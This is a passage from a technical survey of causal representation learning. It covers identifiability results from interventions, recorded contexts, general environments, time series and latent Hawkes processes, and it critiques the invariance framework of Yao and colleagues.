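The method uses only independences between pairs of measurements. Suppose $V_1$ affects $X_1$ and $X_2$, $V_2$ affects $X_3$ and $X_4$, and $V_1 \to V_2$. All four measurements depend on one another in the observational data and after an intervention on $V_1$. After an intervention on $V_2$, only the measurements within $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and within $\{X_3, X_4\}$ remain dependent. These two pairs are the largest sets whose members depend on one another in every dataset, and each pair contains the measurements of one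 hidden variable.

In larger graphs, a set of measurements can remain grouped together under every intervention even though no single hidden variable affects all of them. Jiang and Aragam call this an imaginary subset, and their general theorem assumes there are none. Imaginary subsets can't occur if only one hidden variable has no parents. If every hidden variable has a pure child, they may occur, but the analyst can still work out which hidden variables affect which measurements.

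Independences don't determine the direction of every arrow. In the example, the reversed graph $V_2 \to V_1$ produces the same three patterns with the targets exchanged. Jiang and Aragam prove that the arrows left without a direction are exactly the isolated ones, which go from a variable with no parents to a variable with no other parent. For three variables with an arrow between every pair, the independences narrow the six possible graphs to two. For the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$, they identify only the Markov equivalence class, because reversing isolated arrows one at a time turns the chain into the fork and then into the reversed chain. This ambiguity is the same problem as the swapped labels in the two-variable proof. Under genericity, the densities resolve it because they contain more information than the independences.

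In simulations with quadratic relations, Gaussian noise and a pure child for every hidden variable, graph errors averaged 0.01 for two hidden variables and five measurements, and 2.35 for four hidden variables and eight measurements.

### Fifty simulated systems

To test the two-variable theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated 50 systems with $V_2 = \alpha V_1 + U_2$, drawing $|\alpha|$ at random between 2 and 10. A random three-layer neural network mixed the two variables into two observed ones. Each perfect intervention gave its target a mean of 2 or $-2$, and each of the three datasets had 200,000 observations.

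The learned models were normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks with exactly computable likelihoods. For each system, the team trained four flows, one for each combination of graph (correct or empty) and intervention targets (correct or swapped). They trained each flow from three random starts and kept the one with the best validation likelihood. The model with the correct graph and targets reached an MCC close to 1, and none of the others did so reliably. It also had the highest likelihood on held-out data in most of the 50 systems, so an analyst who didn't know the correct graph and targets could usually pick the right model by its likelihood.

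The experiment provides little evidence about unrestricted mechanisms, since both the systems and the learners were linear and Gaussian. A theorem by Buchholz and colleagues already guarantees recovery in that case from the same three datasets. The experiment does test whether recovery still works with finite data and imperfect training, and with two variables it mostly did. The procedure trains one model for every combination of graph and intervention targets, which von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge becomes intractable even for moderate numbers of variables.

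### Is one intervention enough for more than two variables?

von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that it is, given suitable genericity conditions, and regard the second intervention in their general theorem as sufficient but probably not necessary. The obstacle is the number of ways to mislabel the datasets. There are $n! - 1$ of them, which is 5 for three variables, 119 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. For correctly labelled datasets and a known graph, the theorem of Liang and colleagues already gives the answer, so the difficulty lies in the labels.

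Part of the two-variable argument carries over. In any rival model, some variable has no parents, and its distribution is the same in every dataset except the one in which it is the target. The density ratio between that dataset and the observational data is a function of this variable, so the ratio must also have the same distribution in all the other datasets. Take the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ with $V_3 = V_2 + U_3$, and suppose a rival treats the dataset in which $V_3$ became a fresh standard normal draw as the intervention on its root. The mean of the log-ratio is $-2.5$ in the observational data, $-8.5$ when the variance of $V_1$ rises to 4, and $-0.5$ when $V_2$ becomes a fresh standard normal draw. These means would have to be equal if the rival were correct, so it fails. Repeating the check further down the graph, among cases with the same values of the variables already found,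 seems to rule out the remaining rivals, provided a genericity condition holds at each step. This is a reason to expect the conjecture to be true, but it is not a published proof.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also found some experimental support in a test with three variables, using the graph $V_2 \leftarrow V_1 \to V_3$, nonlinear mechanisms, an observational dataset and one interventional dataset per variable. Over 20 simulated systems, they compared all six assignments of interventional datasets to target variables. Two of these are correct, because swapping the two effects only relabels them. In most systems, one of the two had the highest likelihood, and the selected models approximately recovered the variables. The margin over the wrong assignments was smaller than in the linear experiment with two variables. The models were also given the causal order, and the team did not check which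 arrows they used.

Later theorems avoid the question. Varıcı and colleagues still use two interventions per variable. Ng and colleagues do not require perfect interventions, single targets or the pairing, and they leave the mixing unrestricted, but they need many environments and nonlinear mechanisms with additive Gaussian noise (or noise whose scale varies with the parents). For three variables with an arrow between every pair, the weaker of their two conditions on the diversity of environments requires ten environments. They recover the full graph, and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents. According to Ng and colleagues' comparison, a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues for equally general environments restricts neither the mixing nor the mechanisms, but recovers only the undirected graph that links each variable to its parents, its children and the other parents of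 its children.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published either a proof that one perfect intervention per variable suffices for three or more variables, or a counterexample that satisfies both interventional discrepancy and a reasonable form of genericity.

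## Recorded contexts, shifting environments and time series (2016–2026)

Brain scans, hospital records and videos usually come with labels such as the time of recording, the hospital's name or a diagnosis. These labels divide the data into groups with different distributions, but in most cases nobody intervened on a particular latent variable. The data therefore belong to no single level of the causal hierarchy, but they can still rule out many of the models that fit one i.i.d. dataset. The first theorems to use this covered independent latent variables, and later ones cover causally related variables.

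### Independent components in changing contexts

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into segments and trained a neural network to identify which segment each data point came from. Doing this well requires learning how the segments differ. With unlimited data, the network's last layer gives the log-ratio between each segment's density and the first segment's, the same quantity that the interventional theorems use. An earlier result by Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) required each source to have a different autocorrelation.

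The sources in this model are independent within each segment, and the mixing function never changes. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replaced the segment with any recorded variable $u$, here called the context, and assumed

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(s_i, u).$$

The sources may be correlated overall as long as the context explains the correlation. Height and vocabulary, for example, both grow with a child's age but might be independent among children of the same age. The context can be a class label, the sound that goes with a picture, or the stimulus during a brain scan. It can't be a function of the observation, because knowing, say, the sum of two independent sources makes them dependent.

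Two Gaussian sources with mean zero show how contexts lead to recovery. Suppose their variances change as follows.

| Context | Variance of $S_1$ | Variance of $S_2$ | Log-ratio to context 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | $0.25\,S_1^2 + 0.375\,S_2^2 - 1.04$ |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $0.375\,S_1^2 + 0.25\,S_2^2 - 1.04$ |

The analyst can estimate both log-ratios at every observation but doesn't know the coefficients. Suppose a rival model of the same type, with sources $S_1'$ and $S_2'$, fits all three contexts. Its log-ratios are also combinations of squares, and they must equal the true ones at every observation. That gives two linear equations in $S_1^2$ and $S_2^2$. Their coefficient matrix is invertible, so

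$$S_1^2 = a\,S_1'^2 + b\,S_2'^2 + c,$$

and likewise for $S_2^2$. The left side is never negative, and it is zero along a whole curve of observations, where $S_1 = 0$. The right side is never negative only if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all at least zero. If $a$ and $b$ were both positive, it could be zero at a single point at most. One of them must therefore be zero, and $S_1$ is one of the rival's sources up to scale and sign.

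The contexts must change the sources in different ways. If the variances were 2 and 2 in one context and 4 and 4 in the other, both log-ratios would depend only on $S_1^2 + S_2^2$. Rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin would then leave all three distributions unchanged. In general, if $k$ parameters of each source vary, the theorem in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) requires $nk+1$ contexts whose parameter changes are linearly independent. The version by Hyvärinen and colleagues assumes no parametric family and requires $2n+1$ contexts.

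Shifting only the means of Gaussian sources is not enough to identify them, however many contexts there are. For example, two independent Gaussian sources might have variance 1 in three contexts, with means $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the means are $(0,0)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and the rotated sources are still independent with variance 1. The analyst can undo the nonlinear part of the mixing but not the rotation.

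Khemakhem and colleagues built these ideas into a variational autoencoder, the iVAE, whose latent distribution depends on the context. Their theory also allows independent noise in the measurements. With five sources and 40 segments, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed. Time-contrastive learning did almost as well in this test, but it failed when the mean of one source was enough to recognise the segment, because the classifier could then identify segments without learning the other sources. After publication, the team found an error in its proof for discrete observations and withdrew that part of the result.

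### Why conditional independence falls short of a causal model

Causal variables usually stay dependent within a context. In the running example, $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$, so $V_1$ still influences $V_2$ when the hospital or time segment is fixed. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls the iVAE's latent distribution restrictive because it cannot capture dependencies between latent variables.

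The method can also recover the noise terms $U_1$ and $U_2$ instead of $V_1$ and $V_2$. If the contexts change their variances in the way the table shows for $S_1$ and $S_2$, they satisfy every assumption of the theorem, which then guarantees that the analyst will recover them. This is the spurious ICA solution again, and a series of noise-only interventions would produce such data.

Recovering the noise is useful when the causal variables are observable. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then $X_1$ is independent of the noise term of $X_2$, whereas $X_2$ depends on both noise terms, so independence tests reveal the direction. Khemakhem and colleagues applied this to brain scans of the hippocampus. The graph from the iVAE contained two anatomically impossible connections, but both could be indirect effects. The errors in the graph from time-contrastive learning could not be explained this way.

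### Environments in which every mechanism may change

The interventional theorems allow causal relations among the latent variables, but most require each experiment to change only one mechanism. Real interventions are rarely so precise. RNA interference reduces a gene's expression without cutting the gene off from its regulators, and a psychological intervention is likely to affect several states of mind at once. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) proved the first guarantee for environments that share only the causal graph and the mixing function. Their main theorem assumes linear mechanisms, linear mixing and non-Gaussian noise.

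The chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ in three environments shows how their algorithm works.

| Environment | $V_2$ | $V_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2V_1 + U_2$ | $V_2 + U_3$ |
| B | $V_1 + U_2$ | $3V_2 + U_3$ |
| C | $-V_1 + U_2$ | $2V_2 + U_3$ |

Linear ICA in each environment gives a formula for every noise term as a combination of the measurements. The algorithm then matches the noise terms across environments by their distributions, so different noise terms must have different distributions. The formula for $U_1$ is the same everywhere, so $V_1$ is a root. The formulas for $U_2$ are $V_2 - 2V_1$, $V_2 - V_1$ and $V_2 + V_1$, which span two dimensions, one for $V_2$ and one for its single parent. The formulas for $U_3$ span the combinations of $V_2$ and $V_3$. Up to scale, $V_2$ is the only combination in both spans, so the analyst recovers it exactly. $V_3$ is only in the span for $U_3$, so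 the algorithm may return $V_3$ plus any multiple of $V_2$.

For $n$ latent variables, $n$ environments are enough if the coefficients are in general position. If only one mechanism changes at a time, the number of soft interventions must grow with the square of $n$ in the worst case, because a variable with many parents needs many versions of its equation. In simulations with five to ten variables, the algorithm recovered about 80% of the graphs exactly. Its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold below which it treats a small number as zero.

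### The ambiguity that soft changes cannot remove

The ambiguity in $V_3$ comes from the data, not the algorithm. Suppose we replace $V_3$ with $W_3 = V_3 + V_2$ and keep the other two variables. In the three environments, $W_3$ equals $2V_2 + U_3$, $4V_2 + U_3$ and $3V_2 + U_3$. The new model has the same graph and noise, and with a slightly different mixing function it produces the same observations. More environments of this kind don't help, because for any mechanism $V_3 = g(V_2, U_3)$, the new model can use $W_3 = V_2 + g(V_2, U_3)$. Only a perfect intervention on $V_3$ would help, because it makes $V_3$ independent of $V_2$ while $W_3$ still depends on $V_2$.

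The difference matters for editing pictures with the model. Raising $V_2$ by 1 while holding $W_3$ fixed lowers $V_3$ by 1, so an edit meant to change one attribute also changes another.

$V_2$ can't be mixed with $V_1$ in the same way, because it has a child that $V_1$ doesn't affect directly. Suppose a rival model used $W_2 = V_2 + V_1$. In environment A, $V_3$ would equal $W_2 - V_1 + U_3$, and the model could remove the $-V_1$ term only by adding $V_1$ to its third variable. In environment B it would have to add $3V_1$ instead, but the definition of the third variable can't change between environments. So a variable stays mixed only with its surrounding parents, as in the score-based theory for linear mixing. Since $V_3$ has no children, its only parent is automatically a surrounding parent.

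Jin and Syrgkanis prove that such a rival model exists for every model that meets their conditions, even if each environment changes only one mechanism. They also show that, without assuming linearity, an analyst who has enough soft interventions on each variable and knows which datasets share a target can recover the graph exactly and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents. Assuming faithfulness does not remove the ambiguity.

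### Unrestricted mechanisms and unknown changes

In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked what can still be recovered if the mixing and the mechanisms can take any smooth form, any set of mechanisms may change, and the analyst doesn't know which. Their answer concerns the Markov network, which links two variables if they are dependent given all the others. Unless influences happen to cancel, this is the undirected graph mentioned earlier, which links each variable to its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

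The proof extends the linear system from nonlinear ICA. Two variables have no link exactly when the mixed second derivative of the log-density with respect to them is zero. Suppose a rival model has no link between its variables $Z_k$ and $Z_l$. Writing its log-density in terms of the true variables and differentiating gives, in every environment,

$$0 = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial v_i^2}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial z_k}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial z_l} + \sum_{i - j} \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial v_i \partial v_j}\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial z_k}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial z_l} + \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial z_k}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial z_l}\right) + \sum_i \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial v_i}\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial z_k \partial z_l} + c(z),$$

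where the middle sum runs over the links of the true network. The derivatives of $\log p$ change with the environment. Everything else describes the map between the two models and stays the same, including the volume term $c(z)$, which disappears when one environment is subtracted from another. What remains is a linear system with $2n$ unknowns plus one for each link. If the environments are varied enough, all the unknowns must be zero. At each point, a true variable can then vary with at most one of $Z_k$ and $Z_l$, but which one could still differ from point to point. For independent variables there are no links, and the count reduces to the $2n+1$ contexts of nonlinear ICA.

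None of these equations constrain a rival model that links every pair of its variables. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose, among the models that fit, one with the fewest links, and prove that its network matches the true one up to relabelling. This choice also prevents a true variable from corresponding to $Z_k$ at some points and $Z_l$ at others. Each variable is then recoverable up to mixing with its intimate neighbours, which are the neighbours linked to all of its other neighbours. In the chain, $V_1$ and $V_3$ are not linked to each other, so $V_2$ has no intimate neighbours and is recovered exactly. $V_2$ is an intimate neighbour of both $V_1$ and $V_3$, so each of them may still be mixed with $V_2$.

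The chain, its reversal and the fork all have the same network. Ng and colleagues also recover the directions when the mechanisms add Gaussian noise, using third derivatives of the log-density. If $V_3 = g(V_2) + U_3$ and $V_3$ has no children, the log-density depends on $v_3$ only through $-(v_3 - g(v_2))^2/2\sigma^2$. Its curvature along $v_3$ is $-1/\sigma^2$ everywhere, so the derivatives of that curvature are zero. The curvature along $v_2$ generally varies, provided $g$ is nonlinear in at least some environments. This difference identifies $V_3$ as a variable without children, so its neighbours in the network must be its parents. The procedure then sets $V_3$ aside and repeats the search with the remaining variables.

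For four graphs on three variables, the table lists which variables remain mixed. All others are recoverable up to rescaling.

| True graph | Any mechanism: what stays mixed | Additive Gaussian noise: what stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ | $V_1$ with $V_2$; $V_3$ with $V_2$ | $V_3$ with $V_2$ |
| $V_1 \leftarrow V_2 \to V_3$ | $V_1$ with $V_2$; $V_3$ with $V_2$ | $V_1$ with $V_2$; $V_3$ with $V_2$ |
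| $V_1 \to V_2 \leftarrow V_3$ | All three | $V_2$ with $V_1$ and $V_3$ |
| $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ and $V_1 \to V_3$ | All three | $V_2$ with $V_1$; $V_3$ with $V_1$ and $V_2$ |

For the chain, recovering the undirected network requires at least nine environments, and recovering the full graph requires at least 14. Ng and colleagues tested two three-variable graphs and learned both correctly. The first two learned variables closely matched the true ones, while the third was still a mixture, as expected from the theory. This mixing cannot be reduced further without perfect interventions, because $V_3 + V_2$ also has additive noise and the alternative from the previous section remains possible. The version of their paper published in 2025 claimed a stronger result than that of Jin and Syrgkanis, but the team withdrew the claim in an April 2026 revision after finding that its definition of the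 mixed parents reduces to the surrounding parents.

### The past as context

In a time series, the previous observation can serve as the context. If the latent variables influence one another only with a delay, each depends on the previous state and its own independent noise, so the current variables are independent given that state. The conditional independence assumption therefore allows delayed effects, and every causal arrow points from an earlier variable to a later one.

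Delay also separates the causal effects from the mixing, which is impossible in a single static dataset. Let $X_t = FV_t$ and $V_t = AV_{t-1} + U_t$, with non-Gaussian noise. The noise $U_t$ reaches $X_t$ only through $F$, because it affects the other latent variables only at the next step. The part of $X_t$ that the past does not predict is $FU_t$, so linear ICA recovers $F$ up to order and scale, and regressing on the past gives $A$. This works only if sampling is fast enough. If one latent variable affects another within a minute but a camera takes one picture an hour, the effect looks simultaneous and can no longer be separated from the mixing.

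Gaussian noise causes the usual trouble. Take

$$V_{1,t} = 0.9\,V_{1,t-1} + U_{1,t}, \qquad V_{2,t} = V_{1,t-1} + 0.5\,V_{2,t-1} + U_{2,t}$$

with standard normal noise. The past only shifts the means, which is the case that contexts can't resolve. The rotated variables $W_1 = (V_1 - V_2)/\sqrt2$ and $W_2 = (V_1 + V_2)/\sqrt2$ fit equally well, with

$$W_{1,t} = 0.2\,W_{1,t-1} - 0.3\,W_{2,t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad W_{2,t} = 0.7\,W_{1,t-1} + 1.2\,W_{2,t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

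In this model each variable influences the other, whereas in the true one $V_2$ never affects $V_1$.

Weiran Yao and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear mixing and delayed effects of any smooth form in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (2021) and *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022). Different past states serve as different contexts, so they must change each variable's distribution in sufficiently varied ways. If the dynamics are too simple to do this, changes between recorded regimes can supply the variation.

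### Actions that touch few variables

Robots and laboratory instruments record their own actions, which analysts can use as another context. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) assumes that each action, and each past variable, directly affects only a few latent variables. In the earlier example of two Gaussian sources with means $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the last two contexts could be two different actions. Each action then shifts one variable in the true model, but at least one action shifts both in any partly rotated model. Choosing the model with the fewest effects therefore rules out partial rotations, which the contexts alone could not do.

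The method can choose the wrong model if the true model is not sparse. If the two actions move the means by $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, a 45-degree rotation gives a model in which each action moves one variable, and the method selects that model instead. The theorem excludes this case with a condition on the graph. For actions alone, each variable must be the only target shared by all the actions in some group. The effects must also vary enough. The successor paper, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, no longer assumes a parametric family and describes which variables stay mixed when the condition fails. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies the principle to biology, treating each genetic perturbation as an action that shifts a few unknown latent variables.

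*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the analyst knows which variables an experimenter targeted at each time step. The method looks for a part of the representation whose distribution, given the past, depends on only one target label. A mixture of $V_1$ and $V_2$ would depend on both labels, unless the experimenter always targets the two together. The causal variables may have several dimensions. If interventions on a ball change its horizontal position but never its height, the method assigns only the horizontal position to the ball's variable, and the height may end up elsewhere in the representation.

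CITRIS excludes effects within a time step. Its successor from the same group, iCITRIS, allows them but needs perfect interventions to separate a variable from its parents. *BISCUIT* (2023) doesn't require known intervention targets. It uses a recorded signal, such as the position of a robot's arm, and assumes that each variable behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether the robot touches it.

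### What an intervened time step is

The counterfactual partner of a video frame recorded just after an intervention is the frame the camera would have recorded at the same moment, with the same noise, had the experimenter not intervened. That frame cannot be observed, and the previous frame is not equivalent to it because the latent variables receive fresh noise between frames. In the linear system above, suppose the state is $(1, 2)$ and an experimenter then sets $V_1$ to 3. In the new frame, $V_2$ has mean $1 + 0.5 \cdot 2 = 2$ and variance 1, so it differs from its previous value even though the experimenter did not intervene on it. In the counterfactual partner, $V_2$ would have exactly the same value as in the new frame.

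The frame is a single draw given one particular past, which may never occur again, so it also differs from a fresh sample from an interventional distribution. A fresh sample would come from a system with an arbitrary history, and $V_2$ would scatter around 0 with a variance of 19.8. The frame is useful because the analyst has seen its past and can condition on it. This works only if the earlier frames contain everything that matters about the state. A single photograph of a moving ball, for example, doesn't show its speed.

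### Events in continuous time

Neurons fire and mutations occur at irregular moments, which a model with regular time steps describes poorly. Ren, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry*, study latent Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. The rate of process $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \sum_j \int_0^t \phi_{ij}(t-s)\, dN_j(s),$$

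where $\mu_i$ is a baseline, $N_j$ counts the events of process $j$, and $\phi_{ij}$ describes how strongly and for how long an event in $j$ excites $i$. The causal graph has an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if $\phi_{ij}$ is not zero.

Measurements are taken only at intervals, so Ren and colleagues replace the continuous-time process with event counts per interval, each depending on earlier counts. They prove that these counts approach it as the intervals shrink. At any fixed interval length, however, the analyst can recover only the corresponding discrete process. For example, if one neuron excites another within two milliseconds, both spikes usually fall in the same ten-millisecond interval.

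For linear mixing, the argument uses higher-order cumulants, as in the static models with more latent variables than measurements. The mixing need not be invertible, and the number of processes can be unknown. The cumulants determine the total effect of each process's noise on the measurements, and the team used this to derive conditions for recovering the mixing and the excitations separately. They also built a variational autoencoder based on the theory and applied it to accumulating mutations and neural recordings.

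### Latent variables with hidden common causes

All the theorems on causally related variables so far assume independent noise terms, which rules out hidden common causes of two latent variables. To see what goes wrong without this assumption, let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be standard normal with a correlation of 0.5 that comes entirely from a common cause, and let experimenters replace each in turn with a fresh standard normal draw. Both interventions remove the correlation. Each changes the precision matrix by

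$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.33 & 0.67 \\ 0.67 & -0.33 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank two. The algorithm of Squires and colleagues begins with a rank-one difference, the sign of a variable without parents, and here it finds none. Each variable appears to be a cause of the other.

Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, allow such common causes and any smooth mixing and mechanisms, but the analyst must know the causal graph, including which pairs of variables share a hidden cause, and the targets of each intervention. In their example, a study of epilepsy, sleep affects how well a drug works, the drug affects seizures, and socioeconomic status influences both sleep and the choice of drug. The researchers see only recordings of brain activity from hospitals in two countries where patients sleep for different lengths of time.

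The team distinguishes domains, such as the two countries, from interventions, such as giving a different drug. Earlier work mostly used either several interventions in one domain or observational data from many domains. Here the data can come from any combination of domains and interventions, such as several interventions in one country and none in the other. All domains share the same graph and mixing function, and the analyst states which mechanisms may differ between them.

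They also don't require every variable to be separated from every other. To see what a drug does to brain activity, researchers need a representation of the drug that doesn't contain sleep, since otherwise changing the drug in the model would also change the signs of sleep in the recording. They have less need to separate the drug from the seizures it controls. The algorithm, CRID, takes the graph and the list of datasets and returns a map of which learned variables are free of which true ones. Researchers can run it before collecting any data to check whether a planned set of experiments would separate the variables of interest.

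## Whether invariance matters more than the causal level (2024–2026)

Time series and recorded contexts belong to no single level of Pearl's hierarchy, yet some of them support recovery theorems as strong as those for interventions. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) concluded that results should not be sorted by level. In their view, latent variables can be recovered because something about them stays the same across a known group of observations or datasets, whether or not an intervention is the reason. They also object to calling matched pairs of images counterfactual, because both images are observed and a counterfactual outcome cannot be.

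### What stays the same

Let $A$ be a block of latent variables. An invariance is a property $\iota$ of the block that takes the same value for every member of a group, so $\iota(V_A) = \iota(\tilde V_A)$ for any two members. The framework covers several kinds of data because $\iota$ can be almost any property.

| Group | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, or several views of one case | The value of the block | $V_1$ is 1 before and after an intervention on $V_2$ |
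| Environments | The distribution of the block | $V_1$ is standard normal with and without an intervention on $V_2$ |
| Time steps with recorded actions | The block's distribution given the previous state | A variable that the action does not target follows its usual dynamics |
| Prediction tasks | The variables that several labels depend on | Two labels for a tunnel picture both depend on the green LED |

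In the last row, one label might depend on the red and green settings and another on green and blue. Training a learner to predict both labels from as few coordinates as possible, and to reuse coordinates where it can, favors giving green its own coordinate. The framework also covers methods for prediction under changing conditions, where the best predictor's error should be equal in every environment.

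A second requirement, non-triviality, is that the property must fail for any quantity that depends on a variable outside the block. For example, knowing only that $V_1$ is positive in two observations is not enough to separate $V_1$ from $V_2$, because $V_1 + V_2$ may also be positive in both.

The requirement is easy to meet for matched pairs. In the running example, $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$, setting $V_2$ to 0 in the case $(V_1, V_2) = (1,1)$ leaves $V_1$ at 1 but changes $V_2 - V_1$ from 0 to $-1$, so this pair rules out $V_2 - V_1$ as the invariant quantity.

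The problem is much harder with unpaired datasets. Suppose an intervention replaces $V_2$ with a fresh standard normal draw, and the analyst looks for a quantity with the same distribution in the observational and interventional data. $V_1$ qualifies, but so does $V_2 - V_1$, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 in both datasets. Yao and colleagues argue that non-triviality is equivalent to interventional discrepancy, the condition that the old and new densities have different slopes almost everywhere. This example seems to refute the equivalence, because the slopes differ wherever $V_1$ is not zero.

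Another dataset, in which $V_2$ has mean 2, would exclude $V_2 - V_1$. But if the mixing can take any smooth form, the analyst also has to exclude every curved combination of the two variables. Each added dataset only requires that the region where a combination falls below any given threshold has the same probability as before, so the region can still take many shapes. The interventional theorems avoid this problem because they compare whole densities at every observation, which is a much stronger constraint than matching the distribution of one block.

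### The theorem and the results it absorbs

The recovery theorem assumes that the mixing function is smooth and invertible, and that the analyst knows which observations or datasets share each invariance and how many variables each block contains. In the learned representation, the coordinates assigned to a block must have the invariant property across its group of observations or datasets, and must keep all the information in the block. The theorem then guarantees block recovery of every invariant block at once, which is componentwise recovery if each latent variable forms its own block.

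The true unmixing meets both constraints, so a solution exists. In any solution, the selected coordinates cannot depend on a variable outside the block because, by non-triviality, the invariance property would then fail. They also keep all the information in the block, so they are an invertible function of it. This proof is short, and almost all of the difficulty lies in showing that a given kind of data satisfies non-triviality.

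Variables outside every block generally stay mixed. In the running example, if only $V_1$ is invariant, $V_2 - V_1$ could take the place of $V_2$. As with multiple views, the variables outside the blocks can be recovered as a block of their own if they are independent of the invariant ones and the representation keeps all the information in the data.

Yao and colleagues counted 31 earlier identification results as special cases in their first preprint and 30 in the March 2025 revision. The count is generous, partly because their summary table includes four prediction methods that have no recovery guarantee. For the interventional theorems that restrict the mixing or mechanisms, the team only conjectures that the restrictions serve to find the causal order of the targets, which is much of what those theorems prove, and to narrow the remaining ambiguity to shifts and scales.

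Yao and colleagues also list results that the framework does not cover. Some rely on sparse effects, and others on properties of a single dataset, such as clusters. The context theorems that build on nonlinear ICA, including Zhang and colleagues' work on multiple distributions, require the distributions to differ in enough ways. The framework describes only what stays the same, so it does not capture this requirement.

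A new corollary of the framework claims that one soft intervention per variable is enough for componentwise recovery, with unrestricted mixing and mechanisms, if the causal order of the targets is known. This conflicts with the counterexample for soft interventions on matched pairs, which also applies to unpaired datasets, where a model with $W_2 = V_2 + V_1$ in place of $V_2$ fits equally well. The proof of the corollary identifies the last variable by the fact that its coordinate of the score (the gradient of the log-density) does not change under interventions on other variables. But that coordinate is $-(V_2 - 2V_1)$ for $V_2$ and $-(W_2 - 3V_1)$ for $W_2$. These are equal, so $W_2$ meets the condition too.

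The corollary also does not settle the conjecture by von Kügelgen and colleagues that one perfect intervention per variable is enough, because the conjecture leaves the intervention targets unknown. Yao and colleagues nevertheless present the corollary as settling it.

### Finding the variables and finding the graph

Yao and colleagues' more lasting point may be that recovering the latent variables and recovering their graph require different assumptions. A variable that has exactly the same value in two views can be recovered without any intervention, but this does not show which variable causes which. To recover the graph, the analyst first needs to recover each variable separately and assume faithfulness, and then needs either interventions or a restriction on the mechanisms.

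The restriction they propose is the post-nonlinear model,

$$V_i = \gamma_i\big(m_i(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}) + U_i\big),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is smooth and invertible. It suits latent variables because rescaling does not take a variable out of the model class. If the analyst recovers $V_2^3$ instead of $V_2$, then $V_2^3 = (2V_1 + U_2)^3$ still has this form, with the cube as part of $\gamma_2$. Standard causal discovery for this model can then look for the graph. It fails in the running example itself, because the relation is linear and Gaussian, and the reversed model $V_2 \to V_1$ has the same form.

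Under mild structural conditions, an analyst who has recovered only blocks of latent variables can still use a graph between the blocks, which predicts the same effects of interventions on whole blocks as the detailed model does. Knowing the variables without any graph can also be enough, for example to train a predictor that stays accurate under new conditions, or to choose the patient characteristics that a treatment effect estimate should adjust for.

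### An intervention that makes no causal sense

To test whether existing methods need real interventions, Yao and colleagues simulated the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ and altered $V_2$ in a way that no intervention on this chain could. In this "nintervention", they replaced $V_2$ with an independent draw but let $V_3$ keep responding to the old value of $V_2$. The mechanisms were linear and Gaussian, and a three-layer neural network mixed the variables. They trained an autoencoder with a penalty that made the distribution of two of its coordinates match between the original and altered data.

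Those two coordinates predicted $V_1$ with an R² of 0.86, $V_3$ with 0.87 and $V_2$ with only 0.07, averaged over three versions of the altered $V_2$. So the method recovered the two unaltered variables as a block, consistent with the theorem.

The simulation was easy. A one-standard-deviation change in $V_1$ moved $V_2$ by only 0.016, compared with noise of 0.5, so $V_1$ was nearly independent of the other two variables. The alteration moved the mean of $V_2$ by at least 3.5 standard deviations, so the penalty could easily exclude $V_2$.

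The altered data also fit a causal model with a different graph. $V_2$ is now independent of $V_1$ and $V_3$, whose joint distribution has not changed. A perfect intervention on $V_2$ would produce the same result if $V_2$ were an effect of $V_1$ and $V_3$. An analyst who mistook the alteration for an intervention would therefore find the right block but reverse the arrow between $V_2$ and $V_3$. This supports separating recovery of the variables from recovery of the graph, and it shows that recovering the graph correctly can depend on knowing what the experimenters did.

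### Ants, grooming and a biased estimate

The other experiment uses ISTAnt, a benchmark from a randomized trial in ecology. Researchers filmed ants in groups of three and exposed some groups to a chemical to see how it affected grooming. Annotators label only some of the videos, and a classifier labels the rest. If the classifier makes different errors in the treated and untreated groups, the estimated effect is biased. Cadei and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2024, noted that neither multi-view nor interventional methods fit it directly.

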